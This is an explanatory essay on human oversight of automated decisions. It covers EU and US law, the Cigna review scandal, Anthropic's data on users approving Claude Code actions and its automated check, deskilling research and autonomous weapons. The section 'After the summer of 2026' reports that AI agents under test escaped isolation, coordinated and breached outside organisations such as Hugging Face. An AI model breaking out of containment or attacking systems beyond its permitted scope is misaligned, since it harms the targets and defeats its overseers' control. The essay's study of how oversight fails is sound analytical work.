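Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

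This duty does not generally require anyone to approve each decision. The bank could let its program refuse Anna as long as an employee was able to monitor the program and step in. But when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it. For most decisions, the Act therefore requires supervision of the system in addition to the GDPR's rules on individual cases.

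The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*. Lawmakers adopted a postponement that June in the AI part of the omnibus, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. A July 2026 report in National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers delayed the duty partly because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready. Parliament and governments voted for the delay in public and kept the duty, but applicants like Anna will wait another 16 months for it.

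### American limits on refusals and firings

Several US states have recently required people to make certain health insurance decisions. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer cannot let an AI system refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision. Since 2025, Texas has barred the companies that review treatment for insurers from using automated systems to make a refusal "wholly or partly." Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review such refusals individually, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

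These laws mostly leave insurers free to approve treatment automatically. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, since few patients will object to an automatic approval. It makes less sense if the purpose is to ensure that only a doctor judges what treatment is necessary, because a mistaken approval can also lead to a useless or harmful operation. The states seem more concerned with protecting patients from bad outcomes than with preserving human authority for its own sake.

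California extended its rules on human decisions in 2026. AB 1979, signed that September, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. On 30 September the state adopted the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). From July 2027, an employer who relies "primarily" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee must have a person corroborate the result.

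A law covering decisions that rely "primarily" on a program applies to more cases than one covering "solely" automated decisions. A manager who adds a brief comment to a program's recommendation might avoid a ban on solely automated decisions, but he would probably still be relying primarily on the program. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the reviewer must check either the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If he cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use it. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about her.

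Suppose a warehouse program recommends dismissing a packer because its log shows 14 late shifts. If the manager checks the log and finds only four, he has caught the program's miscount. But if a faulty card reader recorded the wrong times, the log will still show 14, and he would have to speak to the packer to find the error. The law seems to allow either check. It also requires him to corroborate the recommendation, which is less than deciding from scratch whether 14 late shifts justify dismissing her.

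California's ban on AI-only firing tightens the law, but it is a compromise that leaves out hiring. The governor had vetoed a broader bill with the same name in 2025, which covered hiring, promotion and almost every other employment decision, and also protected contractors.

### How much of this was openly debated?

Lawmakers made most of the changes to the wording in public, so the people who lost the arguments knew they were taking place. Britain spent four years on Article 22, including a consultation in which the proposal to delete it got little support. French deputies and senators debated their exceptions, and judges reviewed them. Campaigners have attacked the Commission's omnibus proposal. When governments retreated from it, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the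 wrong direction.

Parts of the process were less open. The Council of the EU marked its February draft "LIMITE," a label that restricts circulation, and EDRi wrote that a draft had "emerged" in the discussions. The British Act lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. Parliament must approve these regulations but cannot amend them. A government could use this power to rule out nominal review or to accept a very light check.

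The everyday meaning of "solely" drew much less debate. Europe's highest court first interpreted Article 22 in the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, 28 years after the directive introduced a similar rule. Until then, banks and employers had to judge for themselves how much human involvement was enough, usually without court review. An employee's review could shrink from ten minutes to ten seconds without any change in the law or the company's written policy. It is hard to establish how often this happened, because the legal texts contain no evidence of how long reviews took.

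Practice sometimes matched what lawmakers had intended. In 1978 the French parliament chose to include the word "sole" in the rule for companies and authorities, but left it out of the rule for judges in the same article. Companies that used a score alongside other evidence were following the law, even if some citizens thought it promised them a human decision. The rule for judges is still in force in much the same form after 48 years. Its stricter wording may have helped it last, but banks and benefit offices also handle far more routine cases than judges do, and had more to gain from automating them.

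## When a person must still approve, who is deciding?

A law that requires a human decision assumes that the human will catch at least some of the machine's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared this assumption with research on how people behave. It covered 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, and 14 emphasised that officials must be free to overrule it. Only seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, and none defined it precisely.

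Green concluded that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them. Sometimes they trust a program too much. Police officers in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be right three times as often as they were. People also overrule programs in harmful ways. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk-scoring program had recommended for release, and they often treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Some regulators take constant agreement with a program as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its output, but more disagreement won't help if people disagree in the wrong cases. But in one study Green cites, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their program's errors.

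In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and when it does, the court's worries about errors and due process apply.

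He also argues that having a human reviewer gives officials a false sense of security and leads them to adopt programs they should reject. He has less evidence for this, mainly cases like *Loomis*, and nobody knows what those officials would have done if they had been forced to choose between using the program without a reviewer and not using it at all.

### 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

Outsiders rarely learn how long a reviewer spends on each case, but internal records revealed this about the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors had to sign off on certain refusals to pay. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from those records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program picked out claims for tests that did not match the patient's diagnosis under Cigna's rules, and the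 doctors rejected them in batches.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for two months. Saving that much of its doctors' time gives an insurer a strong reason not to ask how carefully they read.

Cigna replied that the process covered cheap, routine tests and helped it pay doctors faster. It also said that nobody went without care, because the patients had already had the tests. They could still be billed for them, however. The company's best defence would be that its doctors had thought carefully about which tests suited which diagnoses. Even then, people would have made the medical decision when they wrote the rules, and the signature on each refusal would have added almost nothing, so the review was nominal whether or not the refusals were correct.

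Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead.

### The person who takes the blame

A reviewer with little influence over a decision may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the reviewer protects the technology's reputation.

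One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators switched off emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and part of the reactor core melted. The control room did not show the amount of cooling water directly, so they had to infer it from a misleading reading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident. Newspapers nevertheless put "human error" in their headlines. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

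In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as one, and the safety features Volvo had built into the car were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

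Asking a person for approval can make it even easier to hold them responsible. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal in which the car would change lanes by itself once the driver confirmed with the turn signal. Requiring confirmation might prevent a collision, but it would also make it easier to treat a bad lane change as the driver's decision, even if the car had chosen the moment and she had only half a second to look.

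### What experienced users stop approving

The makers of AI coding agents can measure how approval changes because they can count every click. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before acting, though users could let it approve its own actions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. The rise was gradual, which could reflect habit or well-earned trust.

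Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic thinks experienced users have stopped approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how small the increase is, since experienced users still don't interrupt about 91% of turns.

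Some interruptions also have little to do with supervision. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical information or correct the agent, but 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder work that needs more correction. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. If so, the figures partly compare different people instead of showing how anyone changed.

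People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of actions in complex tasks. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. But this means people check least on the tasks where it would be hardest to work out afterwards what went wrong.

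The people who build Claude Code have changed their own habits too. Willison (2026) interviewed two of them in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Cat Wu recalled that when the product came out in February 2025, she read every permission request extremely carefully and often refused. Thariq Shihipar said, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow." He joked that automatic approval seemed always to have been there, although the team had begun using it only about six months earlier. His remarks show a shifting baseline, even in someone who knew the product's history well.

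The interviewer was Simon Willison, who also passed on the warning that AI companies were normalizing deviance. He admitted that he still mostly ran Claude Code with its permission checks turned off and felt "incredibly guilty about it," though he had recently begun to switch to the automated check. Like the people who cheated in the dots experiment, he had started doing something he still thought was wrong.

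### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone cannot show whether they read the requests, since most may have been harmless. Testing this would require showing users a request they ought to refuse.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

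Anthropic then ran its automated check on the same commands. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked the command** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated check let it through** | 6 | 110 |

The automated check stopped 89% of the commands. If every command had needed approval from both the check and the tester, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person would therefore have improved the result in this test by just over half a percentage point.

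With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way, so sampling error cannot explain such a low refusal rate. The setting is a bigger problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted, so programmers at work may read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them. The drop from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue if the timing was not random, because testers who click "yes" without reading get through 50 requests sooner than those who read. Still, the drop is consistent with the experiments in which people overlooked rare targets.

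Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in which the automated check approved actions. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

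Anthropic was due to make automated approval the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026, a week after publishing these results. On 22 October it announced that most of its other apps would follow the next week. Users who had already chosen a different setting in Claude Code would keep it, and larger organisations got more time to decide. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

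### Did habit empty the check, or was it always empty?

One reading is that people once reviewed the agent's actions but gradually stopped as approving them became a habit. Wu's memory of reading every request fits this, as do the drop within the testers' sessions and the settings people chose. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point skipped permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about running commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Review can lapse this way because a programmer gets tired of clicking in the middle of a project, without anyone deciding that a machine should have more authority.

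The other reading is that asking people to approve every action never worked well, so the company replaced a poor safeguard with a better one. Even early in their sessions, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so habit can at most explain why they got worse. On this view, anyone who wants the old default back is accepting more damage to keep the feeling of control.

Both readings can be partly right, since a weak check can get weaker. They differ on what a good alternative would have been. Anthropic compared its automated check with people who face dozens or hundreds of requests a day, an arrangement its own product had created. It did not test people who get five requests a day, each about something important. That might work better, since in Anthropic's figures users rejected 39% of the work plans that Claude Code presented. Users can reject a plan because they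 dislike it, so the 39% does not show that people are good at spotting danger, but it does show that they still make decisions when they care about the question.

Anthropic has an interest in the result. An agent that does not stop to ask gets more done, and Anthropic promotes this in its announcement, reporting that business users with automated approval submitted about 25% more changes to their code. The company also designed the comparison and chose which results to publish. In its February study, it had already advised governments not to require human approval of every action, because doing so would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The advice may well be right, but Anthropic would have to build that friction into its own products. Until an independent team repeats the experiment with programmers working on their own code, the 13.6% is best taken as strong evidence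 of a problem and a rough guess at its size.

Whichever reading is right, Anthropic changed the default through an open decision rather than by erosion. It announced the change, gave its reasons and let users opt out. But erosion contributed to the decision, because the company's main argument for dropping the approvals was that people had stopped paying attention to them. Once a review has become nominal, hardly anyone will miss it, and abolishing it can seem like a minor change.

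### Does overseeing a machine make people worse at it?

A night's sleep restores a reviewer's attention but may not restore lost skill. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by damaging the abilities that overseeing AI agents requires. Their argument adds two points to Bainbridge's irony of automation. First, a programmer who has lost track of how her program works comes to rely on signs such as a fluent explanation or a passed test. Second, she has to pursue her own goal while judging actions that arrive faster than she can read them, whereas an airline pilot mostly watches.

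The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including whether they approved what the system proposed. Tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as success, they may train the system to produce more such plans. The paper presents this as a risk and does not show that it has happened.

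Some people would reply that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem, but people seldom study explanations closely, and a wrong explanation can make them trust a wrong answer more, as Green also found in the research he reviewed. Others argue that future AI systems will be so reliable that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that the ones people use now need oversight.

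The evidence for lasting damage is limited. It includes users' own reports of boredom and lost concentration, and a few early studies, one of which measured brain activity while people wrote essays with AI help. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, which looks like fatigue or boredom. If fatigue is the whole problem, shorter shifts would fix it. If people are losing skill, they would also need to do some of the work without the agent, as pilots do when they fly by hand. An experiment that followed the same programmers for a year could distinguish fatigue from skill loss.

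Mitchell and her colleagues agree with Anthropic that approval prompts, as companies now use them, do not work. They want companies to rebuild the human check, for instance by having people write down their own view before they see the agent's, or by planting known errors to find out who is still reading. It is unclear whether this could be enough. People would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as they did in Anthropic's test to match the automated check.

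### Answering for what nobody approved

Other companies that sell AI agents are moving away from case-by-case approval. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, said that people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well but soon do a poor job, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compared them to a nurse who answers every alarm on her first day and, after weeks of false ones, misses a real emergency. He calls this normalization of deviance, in the looser sense of the phrase. Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, said that in computer security, people first led the defence, then approved what machines proposed, and now oversee a defence that AI leads.

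These firms still propose some role for people. Amazon records which agent did what and on whose behalf, and holds the person who deployed an agent responsible if its script causes an outage. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering," which is close to Elish's point.

Amazon's rule could either prevent a moral crumple zone or create a new one. It seems fair if the person who deploys the agent can decide what it is allowed to access and has time to think about it. But if her manager expects her to use an agent with broad access, and she has no practical way to predict what it will do, she will take the blame for a script she never saw, whereas under the old arrangement she had at least seen it briefly.

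Developers do much of the deciding before any user clicks anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy does not have to grow with its abilities, because developers can choose how much to give it. A default setting is one such choice, and it applies to everyone who never opens the settings menu.

Anthropic's programmers made a similar choice about their own work. Wu told Willison that people used to review every change to Claude Code. The team stopped human review for particular files once automated review was catching every problem in them, then extended this to more files in what she called "baby steps" over more than six months. A named person must still approve changes to the most critical parts. The team knew where it was heading and said so, which makes this more like a published ten-year plan for driverless trains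 than like creeping change. One weakness is that once nobody reads the changes to a file, a problem that automated review misses may go unnoticed until it causes trouble.

### After the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

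OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. In September it halted training of its latest models after further incidents, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The incidents did not bring back case-by-case approval. Anthropic announced its new default about a week after the news of its own breaches, and extended it in October. This makes some sense, because nobody had been approving the agents' actions one by one in those tests, so the incidents were not failures of that kind of review. A person could not have kept up anyway, since spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files would have taken more than 190 hours.

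The pauses show that people at OpenAI could still decide whether its agents ran at all, and were willing to use that power despite the drawbacks. But to stop a system, people need to know what it is doing. By OpenAI's account, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably behind it.

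## What changes when few people remember decisions made by humans?

Cat Wu of the Claude Code team remembers reading every permission request in 2025. A programmer who starts work in 2035 may never see one. As the people who used to make a decision retire, a society loses their memory of how it was made and their ability to make it. Fewer people may then ask for a human decision because they don't remember humans making it, and those who do ask may find nobody able to make it well.

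### Each generation's idea of normal

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks of its early years as natural and measured losses from there. The next generation started from smaller stocks and did the same. Unlike the change among the Twitter users who stopped remarking on odd weather after a few years, this shift doesn't require anyone to forget anything, because young fishermen never saw the big catches that older ones may still remember.

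Field researchers have since found this pattern in many places. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes a Brazilian fishing community where 73% of the older beach fishermen recognised that people had overfished a certain shark. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there.

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages saw changes in nature. Of the studies' 77 measures, 64 had a clear direction. In 55 of those, older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a richer environment or noticed more decline. But the review counted only the direction of each result, so a tiny difference counted as much as a large one. Researchers may also not have published studies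 that found no difference.

The comparison with sharks is limited because beliefs about how many there used to be differ from norms about who should decide. A young borrower may know that bank managers once decided on loans and be glad that they no longer do. Few people would call the loss of a shark species an improvement, but hardly anyone misses lift operators. Still, people who have only known automated decisions may similarly be less likely to notice that there was ever a choice.

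Forgetting what human decisions were like could also make them seem more attractive. Someone who has never dealt with a 1960s credit manager may imagine a patient listener rather than a man with a list of groups to exclude.

### Replacing people without persuading them

A society's view can change because people change their minds, or because people with one view die and people with another grow up. The table shows an invented population of 1,000 adults over 20 years, in which 400 people die or move away, 400 newcomers replace them, and nobody changes their mind.

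| Group | Accept machine decisions at the start | Accept them 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 400 who leave | 80 (20%) | – |
| 600 who stay | 220 (37%) | 220 (37%) |
| 400 newcomers | – | 280 (70%) |
| **Whole population** | **300 (30%)** | **500 (50%)** |

The rise equals the share of people replaced times the difference between the newcomers' and leavers' percentages, or 0.4 × (70 − 20) = 20 percentage points. The views of those who stay affect the starting level but not the rise.

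A newspaper might report that the public had "come to accept" machine decisions even if no individual had changed their mind and only the makeup of the population had changed. It might report the same thing if nobody had left the population and 200 people had changed their minds. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only if they know the respondents' years of birth or question the same people again.

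Replacement matters for the theory that habit wears down norms, because a norm can disappear as newcomers replace the people who held it, even if no adult gets used to automated decisions. But replacement doesn't explain why the newcomers accept machines so readily. They may have grown up with machines that worked well, or never heard the case for a human decision.

### How often do adults change their minds?

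In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their views since the 1970s, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the same survey to investigate how such changes happen. Between 2006 and 2014, some people answered its questions three times, two years apart.

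If a woman changes her answer between the first and second interviews, her third answer helps show whether she meant it. If her views are settled and the change was a slip or a passing mood, the third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. If she has really changed her mind, it should match the second. Kiley and Vaisey put this into an equation:

third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

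β measures how predictable people's answers are. If φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers are equally informative, which suggests that people's views are settled. As φ approaches 1, only the later one matters, which suggests that people changed their minds and kept their new views.

For example, 2,259 people said in three interviews whether abortion should be legal after a rape, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and second. If all those changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

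Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items in this way and found no evidence of lasting change in about 40% of them. The share of people who made a lasting change was below 1% for most items and never above 5%. Their general finding has since held up on more than 500 questions from the same survey, using a different statistical method.

Gay rights were an exception. All six items on the subject showed lasting change, during years when party leaders were changing their positions and the issue was constantly in the news. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a great deal, but Kiley and Vaisey found that this change came mainly from new generations. Views on machine decisions could follow either pattern. Credit scoring has seldom had the publicity that gay marriage had, so generational replacement seems the better guess for it, but a loud public argument about AI could make adults reconsider.

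The method cannot detect a shift in which everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, because the constant in the equation absorbs it and φ does not change. Yet we might see such a shift if all adults were slowly getting used to the same machines, so the study does not show that habituation is rare. Survey errors also look like temporary changes, which makes views seem more settled than they are, and four years is a short time in which to detect a slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) similarly points out that the evidence for stability comes from short-running surveys, whereas longer ones increasingly show people's views changing after major life events.

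The meaning of a repeated question can change. Confidence in the leadership of the executive branch had the highest φ of any item because the United States had elected a new president between interviews. The question "Should a computer decide who gets a loan?" has the same problem, because computers changed between 2006 and 2026. Someone who said no then and yes now may have applied the same standard of accuracy both times, but to a better machine.

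### An age gap is not yet a generation gap

Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that 70% of 25-year-olds and 30% of 65-year-olds accept automated loan decisions. Acceptance will rise as the older group dies only if today's 25-year-olds keep their views. If people grow warier of machines as they age, 30% of today's 25-year-olds will accept such decisions when they are 65, 70% of the new 25-year-olds will accept them, and overall acceptance will be unchanged.

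Age itself might matter for ordinary reasons. A healthy 25-year-old with no mortgage has less to lose from a wrong decision about medical treatment or credit. Kiley and Vaisey found that on a few questions, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, lasting change was more common among older people. They suggest people may not form a clear opinion on some matters until they have to face them.

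The fishing evidence has the same weakness. Soga and Gaston found no study that had followed people's baselines over time, so every result in their review compares old and young people at a single point in time. They accept that older people may misremember the past, but think this is unlikely to explain much, because almost all the studies came from places where nature really had declined.

To test whether generations forget the norm that a person should make a decision, researchers would need to ask the same question about one specific decision for decades and record respondents' years of birth. They could ask, "Must a person decide whether to refuse a loan?", as long as they also asked how accurate people thought the software was. No known study has followed such a norm across generations in this way. The idea that generations forget these norms is therefore a plausible extension of research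 on fish and forests, but it has not been established. A single poll from 2025 or 2026 could not establish it, however large the gap between young and old.

### Do experts lose the skill?

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill after AI arrives comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

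| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on the software become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

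They also question the results of earlier trials. If using AI makes doctors worse on days without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI will overstate the software's benefit. In the table, AI seems to improve detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures are below the rate before anyone had AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this criticism is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each earlier trial had used AI before.

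The patients and the workload changed at the same time as the software arrived. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remained. She also points out that they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which can strongly affect how much is found. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software.

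The last row of the table makes me more doubtful. If the doctors had only become dependent on the software, switching it on should have brought detection back to 28.4% or higher, but it reached only 25.3%. A busier clinic, or patients with fewer adenomas, would lower detection both with and without the software, and both later figures were lower. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance, though, so this is a reason for caution rather than a refutation. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

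Mori also took part in a trial that did not find deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Their detection rate changed little, though the margin of error allows for a fall to roughly 23%.

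The Norwegian trial was planned in advance and followed each doctor for longer, so it deserves somewhat more weight than the Polish study. But the doctors used different software, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI while the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without it. Doctors who expect the software back tomorrow may behave differently from those who know it is gone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study that still needs testing. That seems right, and the Norwegian result is a reason to expect a smaller effect than the Polish study found.

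### Where would the next experts learn?

Doctors who have lost some skill can recover it with practice, as can pilots who seldom fly by hand, but people who never learned have no skill to recover. Over a generation, it therefore matters more whether beginners still get to make decisions than whether experienced people get out of practice.

Seven of the Norwegian doctors were relatively inexperienced. With AI, they found a polyp in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. After the researchers removed the AI, the rate was 36.3%. Once they adjusted for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss, so the software apparently taught these doctors little. This is weak evidence, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so nobody in the study had learned the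 job with AI from the first day.

Automation can also leave people with less work to learn from. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes, hospitals either had two people read each set of X-rays, as usual, or used AI to support the reading. With AI, the readers' workload fell by 44% and they detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. A hospital would have good reason to choose AI support openly. But if young radiologists learn by reading X-rays, that choice also removes much of their practice, unless the hospital sets some X-rays aside for them.

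When a program takes over most cases, fewer people get enough practice to judge them well. A bank might have 5,000 loan applications a year and ten junior officers, each of whom has to decide 2,000 cases to become a good judge of them. At 500 cases a year each, all ten are ready after four years. If a program decides 90% of the applications, the remaining 500 a year are enough to train only one officer in the same four years. Those are also likely to be the hard cases, so she has to learn from them without having seen many ordinary applications.

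The bank may need only one trained officer, since people decide only a tenth as many cases. Having fewer trained officers matters if the bank also relies on them to check the program or take over when it fails, because that work grows with the number of cases the program handles. The bank could train juniors by letting them decide some ordinary applications before they see the program's answer, but it would be paying for work that the program does almost for free.

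Nobody seems to have traced a profession from fewer junior posts to worse senior judgment. Employment figures can show that firms are hiring fewer young people, but hiring also falls for other reasons, and the figures don't measure how many decisions the remaining juniors make. The delay makes the effect even harder to detect. If the bank stops training juniors this year, its youngest experienced officers may stay for another 30 years, and for most of that time the bank will seem to have saved money without making worse decisions.

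## Why have some decisions stayed in dispute for decades?

Some very old proposals for automating decisions are still in dispute, so time alone does not make people accept them. In 1928 a sociologist published a table for predicting which prisoners would break parole, and in 1954 a psychologist compared clinicians' judgment with statistical formulas. London has run trains automatically since 1968, and since about 1980 warships have been able to fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. Machines now do more of the work in all four fields, but people still argue about which decisions a machine may make.

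### Weapons that choose their targets

In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. A missile that comes over the horizon 24 km away at 300 metres per second will hit in 80 seconds. If six arrive together, the crew has about 13 seconds for each.

These defences caused little controversy because their usual targets have nobody on board, but they can make fatal mistakes. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which also have an automatic mode, misidentified a British and an American jet over Iraq as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. People make such mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, believing it was descending towards them, although the ship's combat system had correctly recorded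 it climbing.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. US policy on them dates from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander might satisfy it by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. The department revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the phrase and again left it undefined, as the Arms Control Association pointed out. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change," according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

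The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. It exempts some weapons that an operator supervises, such as those that defend ships and bases against very fast or very large attacks. In 2012 this exemption covered only the defense of ships, vehicles and bases with people in them. The 2023 version also covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles, so an exemption meant to protect people now extends to drones. Small changes like this can erode a norm, although the department made this one publicly.

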